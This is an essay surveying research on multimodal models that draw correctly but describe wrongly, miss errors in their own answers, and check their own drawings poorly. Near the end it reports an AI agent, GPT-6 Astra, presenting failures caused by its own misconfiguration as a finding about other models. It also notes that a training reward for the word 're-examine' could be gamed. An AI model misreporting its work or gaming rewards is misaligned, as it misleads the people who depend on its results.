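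The evidence from pictures was much weaker. Midjourney drew them, and other models, such as CLIP and Bard, chose between them or answered questions about them. No system had to interpret its own picture, so the results don't show whether one could. Midjourney also drew what was requested less often than the judging models picked the right picture. The claim that AI was better at drawing than at interpreting therefore depended on assuming that average people couldn't match Midjourney's style. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

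### Posters from memory

In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), Aerni, Swanson and colleagues tested ChatGPT, running GPT-5, on nine famous and detailed film posters, including those for *The Matrix* and *Back to the Future*. In the tests, run in August 2025, ChatGPT drew each poster from memory. In a separate conversation, with no picture available, it described the same poster.

On the poster for the second Harry Potter film, Harry holds a sword and the face of Dobby the elf is in the lower left corner. ChatGPT drew the poster almost exactly, but described Harry as holding a lit wand and Dobby as being in the far background. It also included Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix in its description, though none of them are on the poster.

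The scoring worked as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.1 compared the real poster with the drawing and, separately, with the description. It noted which details were right, wrong, missing or invented.
2. It merged these notes into one list of requirements for both. Invented details became negative requirements, such as that Snape must not appear.
3. It graded the drawing and the description against the list.

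The researchers repeated this three times for each poster and checked all the results by hand. On average, the descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements and the drawings about 6%. Counts from one grading run, totaled across the nine posters, show the kinds of errors.

| Error | Requirements | Descriptions | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a detail that is on the poster | 122 | 19 | 3 |
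| Got a detail wrong | the same 122 | 24 | 3 |
| Included an invented detail | 21 | 20 | 0 |

Aerni and colleagues emphasise that the descriptions contained about 95% of the possible major inventions. That figure is close to circular, because the list of possible inventions came from errors Claude had found in these same outputs. But the main result doesn't depend on it, since without the negative requirements the descriptions still failed 35% of the time in this run, compared with 5% for the drawings.

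The comparison favoured the drawings because, when ChatGPT offered several pictures, the researchers kept the most accurate. They also excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and two versions of Grok, which couldn't reproduce any of the posters. Excluding them was reasonable, since the comparison requires a model that can draw the posters correctly, but it means that the paper's claim about "leading frontier models" is based on only one model.

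The experiment also tested memory rather than sight, because ChatGPT wrote the description without its drawing in view. It might have described the poster well if it could see it, so a wrong description from memory is not an unnoticed visual error. It does show that ChatGPT's text about a picture it can draw is a poor guide to what the picture contains. Doubao's egg drawings suggested the same, since its text matched the request rather than the number of eggs in the image.

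In September 2025, Aerni and colleagues told ChatGPT to visualise each poster before describing it, but this didn't solve the problem. ChatGPT could not draw while reasoning, so the instruction gave it no picture to consult.

### Invented faces and invented words

ChatGPT's training text might explain the poster result. Web pages about a Harry Potter film often mention Dumbledore and Snape but rarely describe where they stand on the poster. Aerni and colleagues made up their own pictures and names to remove the influence of misleading text. They trained two small open unified models, Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) and Harmon (1.5 billion), to draw the pictures.

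One set contained 600 portraits of fictional people, covering every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. Given only a name, such as Halsey Welson, the trained models drew a face with mostly the right features. When they answered multiple-choice questions about the same people, they were only about a third as accurate as when drawing, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

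A model could draw these portraits by memorising each one as a whole. The other set tested whether the models had learned something more general. Its 840 pictures each combined a shape, a position, a background colour and a pattern, and every option had an invented name, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. The models trained on 80% of the combinations and could also draw the rest with high accuracy, so they had learned what each word meant for a picture. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, yet when asked which position a word stood for, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

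During this training, the researchers changed only the language part of each model. The models therefore had to store what they learned in the same part that writes text, and they still couldn't express it in words.

These experiments rule out misleading text as the cause, but a lack of relevant text could still be responsible. The training paired names with pictures and never included a sentence such as "Halsey Welson has green eyes", so the models had no practice in putting this knowledge into words. Aerni and colleagues compare the effect to the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned that A is B often fails to infer that B is A.

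In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice at drawing helps. They invented 350 facts of seven kinds, such as the number on a player's jersey, the shape of a badge and the title of a book. Three unified models learned to draw the jerseys, badges, books and other subjects from about 8,500 pictures. The captions never stated the facts, so the models could learn them only from the pictures.

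In another condition, the researchers also trained the models on linked examples for half of the people and objects. In each example, the model draws the person or object, describes what the drawing shows and answers a question about it in one response. They then asked the models about the other half, whose facts had appeared only in pictures.

| Model | Drawn correctly | Answered in text | Answered in text, after linked training | Drew first and then answered, after linked training |
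|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

Li, Hong and colleagues conclude that some knowledge passes directly from drawing to text, but without linked training the evidence for this is weak. Only SenseNova-U1 scored higher overall than guessing, which would give about 16%, and most of its advantage came from questions about which of two countries was larger. It drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never gave the right number in text.

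The effect of linked training is more convincing but very uneven. SenseNova-U1's accuracy on badge shapes rose from 20%, the level of guessing, to 84%, but no model could state a jersey number or a book title that it had learned only from pictures. When the models drew a picture before answering, accuracy on jersey numbers rose from zero to 36% for GLM-Omni and 20% for SenseNova-U1. Drawing gave them an actual picture to read, unlike the instruction to visualise the film posters.

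### Right in words, wrong in the picture

Models also fail in the opposite way, working out the right answer in text and then drawing something else. ChatGPT did this when it proposed a liner for a leaking coffee cup and drew a cup without one. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GapEval, a test that measures such mismatches with 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. One type of question shows, for example, three ducks and two birds and asks the model to swap the numbers. The model can answer by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them.

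Wang and colleagues describe testing nine unified models, although their results list eleven. These are the scores for BAGEL and for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, the model with the smallest overall gap:

| Type of question | BAGEL, text | BAGEL, picture | GPT-Image-1, text | GPT-Image-1, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88.2% | 58.5% | 95.9% | 68.0% |
| Swapping numbers | 17.0% | 8.4% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
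| Following editing instructions | 59.2% | 75.7% | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Reasoning | 35.7% | 5.4% | 73.0% | 56.1% |

The OpenAI columns may compare two different models, because the paper's sample answers pair text from GPT-5-mini with pictures from GPT-Image-1. BAGEL is a better test of whether one model does equally well in text and pictures. On reasoning, it was right almost seven times as often in text as in pictures, but it did better with pictures on editing instructions.

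A lower score for pictures could simply mean that drawing is harder, so it is more informative to compare BAGEL's text and picture answers to the same questions. On world knowledge, it got both right 52.2% of the time. This implies that it gave the correct text answer to about 89% of the questions it drew correctly and about 87% of those it drew wrongly, so its ability to draw an answer was almost unrelated to its ability to state it. That is surprising if both abilities use the same knowledge, though grading errors may hide part of the relationship. The grader, GPT-5-mini, disagreed with human graders on 8% of a sample.

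Wang and colleagues also give each model a gap score from 0 to 100, using a statistical model that estimates ability and task difficulty separately. These scores are hard to interpret. On swapping numbers, the model EMU3.5 was right 3% of the time in text and never in pictures, yet its gap score was 93. GPT-Image-1's gap score for reasoning was only 53, although its two accuracies were much further apart. The accuracies are the better guide, because a model that nearly always fails in both text and pictures doesn't have a large gap in the ordinary sense.

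To see whether new knowledge spreads between interpreting pictures and drawing them, the researchers trained three models on about 100 facts, some of them deliberately false, such as captions that called a banana an apple. Training BAGEL and OmniGen2 to interpret pictures according to the false captions greatly changed their interpretations but hardly affected their drawings. Training Show-o to draw according to the captions had the reverse effect. Only about 20 facts were available for testing, but the differences were large.

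### Why conclusions do not reach the drawing

Li and colleagues, who created GIR-Bench, examined one of BAGEL's failures. They asked for a picture containing a famous phrase, which they described without quoting. In its reasoning trace, BAGEL correctly identified the phrase as "I Have a Dream" and rewrote the request to include it, but the picture it then drew did not contain the phrase. When the researchers submitted BAGEL's rewritten request as a new prompt, BAGEL drew the words correctly. It could therefore work out the phrase and draw the letters, but it didn't use its conclusion when drawing the first picture.

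They propose three causes for such failures in unified models:

- Reasoning happens in the language part, while the part that draws has learned to make good-looking pictures and not to obey logical conclusions.
- Many systems join the two parts through a narrow connection, which compresses a detailed conclusion into a small number of tokens.
- Training data mostly pairs a finished caption with a finished picture. Models see few examples in which reasoning leads to a partial picture and then to a corrected one.

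The narrow connection probably doesn't explain BAGEL's results, because its two sides share attention at every layer. The lack of suitable training data is a better explanation, and the benefits of linked training support it. But Li and colleagues inferred these causes from comparisons and individual cases, and did not test them by changing how a model was built or trained.

Writing out the reasoning first helps with some tasks and not others. In one GIR-Bench puzzle, the model must draw four animals, each a duck or a dog, with ten legs in total, so the correct picture has three ducks and one dog. Reasoning before drawing raised BAGEL's score on such puzzles from 0.056 to 0.249, where 1 is perfect. On tasks where the model had to infer a phrase, reasoning lowered the score from 0.163 to 0.120. The drawing may therefore not follow the reasoning trace, even when the trace reaches the correct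 conclusion.

### Models that contradict their own examples

Text models show a similar inconsistency when there are no pictures at all. Mancoridis and colleagues, who found that models often define a concept correctly and then misapply it, wanted to know why. A model might have a consistent but slightly wrong idea of the concept, or several conflicting ideas. They tested for conflict with a measure they call incoherence:

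1. The model writes an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, or something that is deliberately not an example.
2. In a separate query, the researchers show the model its own text and ask whether it is an example.
3. They take the share of cases in which the two disagree and double it, so that 0 means no contradictions and 1 means the model might as well be guessing.

The average score was 0.22, which means models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. By early 2025, some models already rarely contradicted themselves in this way.

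A second procedure covers more subjects. After a model answers a benchmark question correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. It also grades answers that it has made slightly wrong on purpose, because otherwise a model that approved everything would look perfect. The average score was 0.62 on the same doubled scale, so the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve a wrong answer.

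Under both measures, a model scores worse for noticing its own errors. If GPT-4o writes a bad slant rhyme and later rejects it, the contradiction raises its incoherence score, whereas approving the rhyme would give it a perfect score. High incoherence could therefore mean either that a model has a confused concept or that it judges better than it writes. Telling these apart would require checking which of the two responses was correct.

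The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* also objects that the argument by Mancoridis and colleagues assumes a person who can define a concept can also use it, but students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues also did not test a comparison group of people, so nobody knows how large the gap would be in people. They do give examples of errors that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. They also found that requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition only modestly improved performance on further questions.

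Another criticism in the post is that doubling makes the failure rates look worse. This is fair for classification and the two self-grading measures. But the post also halves the failure rates for producing and editing examples, and Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only scores for tasks with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The 40% failure rates for producing and editing examples should therefore not be halved.

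The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position. It compares the results to a gap between knowing and doing, and describes models' practical understanding as "real but uneven and tied to the statistics of the training data".

### Split knowledge or no concept

These mismatches could mean that a model has the relevant knowledge, but in poorly connected parts, so it can use the knowledge for some purposes and not others (the split-knowledge reading). They could also mean that it has only learned separate habits for drawing and for writing, without knowing what a badge or a slant rhyme is (the no-concept reading).

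In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue for the split in general terms, building on their earlier point that shortcuts and sound mechanisms work side by side in the same model. When a person explains something well, we reasonably expect them to be able to use it too, because in people these abilities usually go together. We can't safely assume this of language models. Nor can we safely conclude from a bad answer that a model lacks a sound procedure, because other mechanisms may have overridden it.

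One of Queloz and Beckmann's examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another works out that it ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. The proposal is that a model understands something to the extent that it has sound mechanisms for it, uses them when needed, and produces output determined by them. By that standard, BAGEL had a sound mechanism for identifying "I Have a Dream", but the mechanism did not control the drawing. Queloz and Beckmann's evidence comes from text, so applying their proposal to pictures goes beyond that evidence.

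The split-knowledge reading could excuse any failure, since one can always suppose that the missing knowledge is somewhere else in the model. To be testable, it needs a prediction that could turn out false. One such prediction is that teaching a model to connect drawing and writing for some objects should help it talk about others. SenseNova-U1's results on badges confirm this. Linked training on other badges could not have taught it the shapes of the remaining ones, so its 84% accuracy on those must have come from what it learned through pictures. But the linked training ran alongside the picture training, so it may have made the model store the shapes in a more usable form instead of giving it access to knowledge it would have had anyway.

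Jersey numbers fit the split-knowledge reading less well. Even after linked training, the models could not state any number they had learned only from pictures. Some could read the number off their own drawing, but that doesn't show that the language part could access it before it was drawn. For these facts, the models may know only how to draw the right digits.

The film posters are poor evidence for either reading. A model with a good memory for pictures can copy a poster without having the concept of a sword. ChatGPT can write about swords, but it lacked a link between this picture and the words for what is in it. The invented words are better evidence, because the models could combine them correctly in pictures they had never seen. Doing so is part of having a concept, even though the models couldn't say what the words meant.

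If knowledge is split in this way, the no-view explanation applies even to unified models, which draw and write with shared parameters. Such a model's text may reflect only the request and its training text about the subject, so it would need the finished picture as input to find an error in its drawing.

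## The same mistake in a model's own answer and in someone else's

Showing a model its own finished work won't help if the model overlooks errors there that it would catch elsewhere. Researchers can test for this by giving a model the same error twice, once as its own and once as someone else's. If the model corrects the error only when it is presented as someone else's, it must know enough to recognise the mistake, so ignorance of the subject can't fully explain why it missed its own.

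Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran this test on text. The simplest example goes as follows:

1. A user asks what 1 + 1 is.
2. In one version, Tsui puts the sentence "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. It adds nothing and ends the reply.
3. In the other version, the same sentence appears in the user's message, straight after the question. The model replies that this is incorrect and that the answer is 2.

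Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it like this:

blind spot = 1 − (correct final answers with the error in the model's reply ÷ correct final answers with the error in the user's message)

A score of 0 means the model corrects errors equally well in users' messages and in its own replies, and 1 means it never corrects an error in its own reply. Fourteen open models without reasoning training averaged 0.645. A model with that average score that corrected 80 out of 100 errors in users' messages would correct only about 28 of the same errors in its own replies.

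The tests included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 mathematics problems with errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 problems with errors that language models had actually made. The blind spot was about as large on logic and object-tracking puzzles, at 62.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model of 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

The two versions differ in more than whose error it is, because a model can stop once its own reply contains an answer but is expected to respond to a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two factors. A new turn is probably not enough by itself, at least for pictures, since an empty user message hardly helped the largest thinking model in VisualSwap.

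### Training on answers without mistakes

Tsui traces the blind spot to the later stages of training, when a language model learns from examples of good answers. People who write or rate these examples prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui makes this claim only about these examples, not about all the text a model learns from.

To check this, Tsui counted words and phrases that can signal a correction, such as "wait", "hold on" and "however". In five ordinary training sets, the typical example contained none. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. These counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because reasoning traces are long and "however" often doesn't signal a correction.

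Retraining a model provides better evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, fewer than 2% of which were about mathematics. The table compares the model's blind spot before and after this training with that of a version DeepSeek trained on about 600,000 traces.

| Test | Before | After 5,306 traces | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 0.829 | 0.088 | 0.490 |
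| Mathematics with inserted errors | 0.971 | 0.347 | 0.134 |
| Mathematics with real model errors | 0.889 | 0.212 | 0.005 |

The 5,306 traces contained too little mathematics to teach the model much of it, so they probably taught it to apply what it already knew. But a small blind spot doesn't mean that a model corrects most errors. On the problems with real errors, the retrained model did almost equally badly in both cases, reaching the right answer 23.2% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 29.5% when it was in the user's message.

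Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not start doing so on their own. This result supports the unused-ability explanation more strongly than any of the picture experiments so far.

### What reasoning training changed

Methods from 2023 such as Self-Refine had a model criticise its own draft and then revise it. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that such revision could fail when the model received no useful outside feedback, such as whether its answer was correct.

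Developers have since trained models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. This also rewards traces in which the model makes an error and then corrects it, so models learn to produce such traces. Tsui found that reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they did slightly better when the error was their own. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time in ordinary mode, 79.3% with "Wait" added, and 89.4% in thinking mode. The title of the 2023 paper is therefore out of date for problems like these.

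These results come mostly from errors that the tested model didn't make itself. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of these, far below 64.5%. This is a minimum for the share of natural errors that a model has the knowledge to catch, because a model may fail to use its knowledge even when the error is attributed to the user. Whatever led a model to make a mistake will often still mislead it when the mistake is attributed to someone else.

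### From text to pictures

To correct "1 + 1 = 3", a model needs only the question and what it has already learned. To correct a misread angle, it also has to get the right information from the picture. Self-Correction Bench doesn't test that, and two results from VisualSwap suggest that its findings apply only partly to visual errors. A "Wait" in the model's own reasoning did little to make it reread the picture, and thinking models did worse than ordinary ones. Reasoning training may have taught models to re-examine their words but not pictures.

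Training data could again be responsible. Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026), in *Think, Look, and Revise*, report that the examples used to train models with visual tools rarely show a failure being detected and corrected. They trained small models on examples that do, and in most of these a tool such as an object detector returned a wrong result. The models learned to compare the tool's output with the picture, and then to try again or rely on their own view.

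Their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 67.9% across a range of visual tests, compared with 62.0% for the untrained model and 66.8% for an earlier model that also used tools. Learning to correct errors could therefore account for about one point of the gain. The training also rewarded the model for including the word "re-examine" in a trace that ended in a correct answer, and penalized it for including the word when the answer was wrong. A model could earn that reward by writing the word on easy questions without re-examining anything.

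### When one model answers and checks

The most direct visual evidence comes from medicine. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models, three medical and three general, answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged its own answer in a new conversation that included the image and the question. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

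The study's results by dataset imply that the models accepted about 84% of their correct answers and 73% of their wrong ones. A model was only about 1.15 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, so its approval is nearly useless as a check. Medical pictures are an especially hard case. Five of the models accepted wrong answers at rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general pictures.

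To test whether the models were lenient only with themselves, Jin and colleagues gave each of the six models wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers and how convincing its errors are. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the error was the model's own. A model that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

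This probably has a different cause from the similar blind spot in text. In Self-Correction Bench, models often corrected an error once it was moved out of their own reply. Here, each model judged its own errors in a new conversation, where nothing marked them as its own, and still accepted them more readily than someone else's.

A model's own errors come from questions on which its vision or knowledge has already failed, and the same failure can mislead it when it checks its answer. Another model's error may concern a detail that this model sees clearly. Poor perception can therefore make a model miss more of its own errors than of others' even if it has no preference for its own work. If poor perception is the explanation, we should expect equal results for a model's own errors and someone else's only when the errors are identical, as Tsui's were.

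A further experiment supports this reading. Jin and colleagues took questions that models had answered wrongly and had them answer again without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. The models could not have been deferring to their earlier answers, because they didn't have them.

### Why a second look is not an independent check

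Suppose a model answers 30% of questions wrongly, and a checker fails on 30% of questions. If the two fail independently, the checker misses an error on only 9% of questions. If the checker fails on exactly the questions that the model gets wrong, it catches none of the errors, and the figure is 30%.

The medical models were close to the second case. Their first answers were wrong on about 59% of the questions. If 79% of those errors recur on a second attempt, then for every 100 questions, about 47 of the 59 wrong answers will be repeated and only 12 will change, and the new answers may also be wrong. Getting the same answer twice from a model is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

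Repeated checking can lower accuracy. Jin and colleagues let each model revise its answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts as feedback, and average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. The models corrected only 1.5 to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

Having the model ask itself more questions doesn't solve the problem either. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B check its answers to questions about general pictures and try again if it rejected them. Its final accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% across five different checking instructions. When it wrote and answered its own checking questions first, accuracy fell from 51.7% with one question to 50.2% with three. The drop is small, but the extra questions didn't help. Using a separate model as the checker did raise accuracy, and larger checkers generally helped more.

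### Asking about one detail

Jin and colleagues did improve the medical models' checks without adding a second model. Their method, MirageCheck, reconsiders each answer that a model has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its original answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the picture. If one answer placed a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, it might ask which side the shadow is on.
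2. In a new conversation, the model receives only the picture and the neutral question, and records what it sees.
3. The model then compares this record with the two answers, which appear in random order. The original answer stands only if the record supports it.

The new answer in the first step only identifies a detail to look for and doesn't count as a vote against the original. The model then looks for that detail without information about which answer it is testing, so it can't simply argue for the original.

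MirageCheck cut the models' acceptance of wrong answers from about 73% to 39.5%. The best competing method, in which the model describes the picture before seeing the answer it must judge, cut it to 58.9%. But with MirageCheck the models also accepted fewer correct answers, about 62% compared with 84% before, based on the published averages. They were then about 1.6 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one, so their approval was better evidence of correctness than before, but still weak.

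MirageCheck prevented the loss of accuracy over five rounds of revision but didn't raise accuracy, and the models finished at 41.27%. On MedXpert-QA, a difficult benchmark of expert medical questions, it gave the models no help in telling correct answers from wrong ones. If a model can't recognise the relevant finding in an X-ray, asking it a narrower question about that finding won't help.

MirageCheck used the same models without further training, so some of the errors it caught must already have been within their ability. That supports the unused-ability explanation for those errors. The 39.5% that remained may reflect poor perception, missing medical knowledge or a badly chosen question, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

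### Errors in other people's reasoning

Models also miss many errors that aren't their own. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, collected 1,997 pieces of reasoning about pictures, each with a single error that GPT-5 inserted and human experts checked. One example has the correct base and height from a picture of a triangle, 10 and 6, but gives the area as 60 because it leaves out the step of halving the product.

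Twelve models had to classify each error as one of reading the picture, applying knowledge, understanding the question or reasoning. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, chose correctly 66.65% of the time, compared with 76% to 90% for human experts and 23% for guessing. When "no error" was also an option, Gemini's score fell to 61.39%. The score of GLM-4.6V, an open model, fell much further, from 50.2% to 28.7%, which suggests that it often accepted flawed reasoning.

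These scores don't show exactly how many errors the models missed. A model that noticed the wrong area but called it a reasoning error rather than a misapplied formula would get no credit, so Gemini may have noticed more than 61% of the errors. But because all the reasoning in the test was flawed, a model that objected to everything would lose no points, so the test can't measure how often models raise false alarms.

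The ability to name an error also seems partly separate from the ability to solve the problem. Shi, Xie and colleagues gave Gemini the original questions from 200 cases in which it had named the wrong type of error. It answered 74.5% of them correctly, compared with 85.5% in cases where it had named the error correctly. So Gemini could often solve a problem but not name the error in someone else's solution. Neither ignorance of the subject nor a tendency to overlook its own errors can explain those failures.

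The same study suggests that flawed reasoning hurts a model's accuracy less when it comes from someone else. On 200 questions, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 78.5% correctly without a flawed solution in the prompt and 80.0% with one. In VisualSwap, the same model's accuracy fell by 17.9 percentage points when it continued from its own reasoning about an earlier picture. The comparison is loose because the questions differ and only about a third of the errors in MMErroR concern reading the picture. But it is consistent with Tsui's finding that models correct errors in a user's message more readily than errors in their own reply.

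### How models judge their own work

A model may also rate its own work too highly, which researchers call self-preference. This differs from missing an error, because a model could detect the flaws in its own work and still choose it over something better. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes came with more of it.

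The size of the effect varies with the task. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models judging stories only slightly favoured those from their own model family. A story's quality is partly a matter of taste, so this slight preference is weak evidence about whether models overlook mistakes in their own work.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the group expects of its employees. That result doesn't by itself mean that the models overlooked their own mistakes.

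An earlier round of the same tests did include a clear case of a missed error. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra had chosen the limit itself, so it had the information it needed to find the cause, but it presented the failures as a key finding about what the other models could do.

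## Drawings checked and unchecked by the model that made them

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, drew a poster about the kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, by writing SVG code. The programmer Simon Willison had asked for the poster, and he explains in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (2026) that he had to help. He was working in Google's AI Studio, which doesn't render SVG, so the model had its code but no picture of the poster. When some text was too long for the rounded box around it, Willison sent the model a picture of the fault and wrote "The text here doesn't fit the pill, fix it". He then sent two more pictures and wrote "Also these". He describes the finished poster as "pretty solid".

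The overflowing text is a good example of an error that can be explained by the model not seeing its drawing. SVG code normally gives the position and font size of a line of text but not its width, which depends on the font the rendering program uses. The model can only estimate the width, and if the estimate is too low, the text runs over the edge. A skilled designer typing coordinates with the screen switched off would make the same mistake, so it is weak evidence about what the model understands.

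The poster shows that the model could repair these faults, but not that it would have found them on its own. Willison had chosen the pictures, and by saying "also" he told the model that the last two had the same kind of problem as the one before.

### Writing, rendering, inspecting and repairing

A coding agent, a model that can run programs as well as write them, can do for itself what Willison did by hand:

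1. The model writes code for the drawing.
2. An ordinary program renders the code as a picture.
3. The same model, or another one, receives the picture and the original request, and either approves the drawing or lists its faults.
4. The model revises the code and returns to the second step, until the checker approves the drawing or the loop reaches a set limit.

In *Render-in-the-Loop*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models their drawings much earlier, after every few shapes. They first tested Qwen3-VL and GPT-5, neither of which had been trained for this, and found no consistent improvement. The drawings often got worse. When GPT-5 reproduced illustrations, the measured visible difference from the originals rose from 0.345 to 0.388.

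So receiving the picture isn't enough. But the models had to continue an unfinished drawing, which is a different task from finding faults in a finished one. Drawing in many small steps may also have lowered the quality, regardless of what the models saw.

Liang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 850,000 drawings divided into steps, showing it the picture so far after each step. The visible difference between its drawings and the originals was 0.193 for illustrations and 0.188 for icons, down from 0.318 and 0.312 for the same model after ordinary training. The ordinary version left out the bars when asked for a monitor showing a bar chart, and drew something like an eye when asked for a fried egg. Running the trained model with blank pictures in place of the real ones would show how much of the gain came from seeing the drawing rather than from learning to work in steps.

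Some faults remained even after this training. In one case the model drew a rainbow but not the house that belonged with it, and in another it drew an ordinary clock instead of a melting one. The model can also only add shapes, so it can paint over an early mistake but can't delete it. Even a model that noticed the mistake might therefore be unable to correct it.

### How well a model checks its own diagrams

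The best data on checking come from TikZ, a language for drawing scientific diagrams in code. TikZ code is hard to interpret without rendering it. From the code for a drawing of a shark, GPT-4 guessed that it showed an abstract landscape, and Gemini 3 guessed a seagull. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher et al., 2026) tested models on 100 requests to change existing TikZ drawings. After each attempt, a checker scored the result from 0 to 1 and commented on it. This repeated until a version scored 1 or the model had produced five versions. Eight people then rated the pictures from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as perfect.

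The study used two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-30B. The table shows how well Gemini judged its own drawings.

| What the checker received | Perfect drawings it approved | Approved drawings that were perfect | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 96.7% | 68.3% | 0.172 |
| Pictures only | 82.2% | 76.2% | 0.456 |
| Code and pictures | 95.2% | 71.2% | 0.448 |

Reux and colleagues don't report how many faulty drawings the checker caught, but we can estimate it. In another run with Gemini's drawings, 60.1% were perfect. If the same share applies here, 1,000 drawings would include 601 perfect and 399 faulty ones. The checker that received only pictures would approve 494 of the perfect drawings. Since these make up 76.2% of its approvals, it would also approve 154 faulty ones. It would catch the other 245 faulty drawings, or 61% of the 399, and wrongly reject 107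 perfect ones, or 18% of the 601.

By the same calculation, the checker with both code and pictures has a catch rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the checker with only code has rates of 32% and 3%. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed share of perfect drawings. The picture-only checker would catch 69% of the faulty drawings if that share were 55%, but 52% if it were 65%. Many of the missed faults may also have been small, since a drawing that people rated "mostly applied" counted as faulty.

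Seeing the picture seems to have nearly doubled the share of faults Gemini caught, as we would expect if models miss errors because they can't see what they drew. The rise in false alarms suggests that part of this increase came from Gemini simply objecting more often. But its judgments also correlated more strongly with human ratings, so the pictures did help it tell better drawings from worse ones.

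Even so, the checker missed roughly two in five faulty drawings when given the picture. The study's best result was an F1 score of 0.815, which combines the two percentages in the table. A checker that approved every drawing would score 0.75.

The effect on the finished drawings was small. Gemini started with about 75 perfect drawings out of 100, and checking its own pictures added two, although the paper's summary puts the gain at five. Reux and colleagues also tried a checker that compared each drawing with versions people had already marked as perfect. With this checker Gemini reached 85, mostly because it stopped revising drawings that were already right. Such a checker needs the answer in advance, but the result shows how much Gemini lost by misjudging when to stop.

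Qwen started with 20 to 24 perfect drawings and reached 33 to 36 when Gemini checked them. When Qwen checked its own drawings, it gained about as much as it did from a fake checker that always replied, "The customization is not applied, please apply it," so its improvement is no evidence that it noticed any errors. Only about 30% of its own drawings that Qwen approved were perfect, compared with 67% of those Gemini approved when checking from the pictures. Gemini is the stronger model and is also less likely to share Qwen's errors, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

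### When checking makes a drawing worse

Checking improves a set of drawings only if the repairs outweigh the damage that false alarms cause. For one round of checking, the change in the share of correct drawings is

(1 − p) × d × r − p × f × s,

where p is the share of drawings that are correct at the start, d is the share of faulty drawings that the checker catches, and f is the share of correct drawings that it wrongly rejects. The chance that a revision fixes a faulty drawing is r, and the chance that a revision spoils a correct one is s.

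Suppose r is 30% and s is 50%. These values are invented, but the catch and false-alarm rates below are the estimates for Gemini.

| Checker | Starting with 60 correct out of 100 | Starting with 85 correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 42%, false alarms on 5% | 63.5 | 84.8 |
| Catches 61%, false alarms on 18% | 61.9 | 80.1 |

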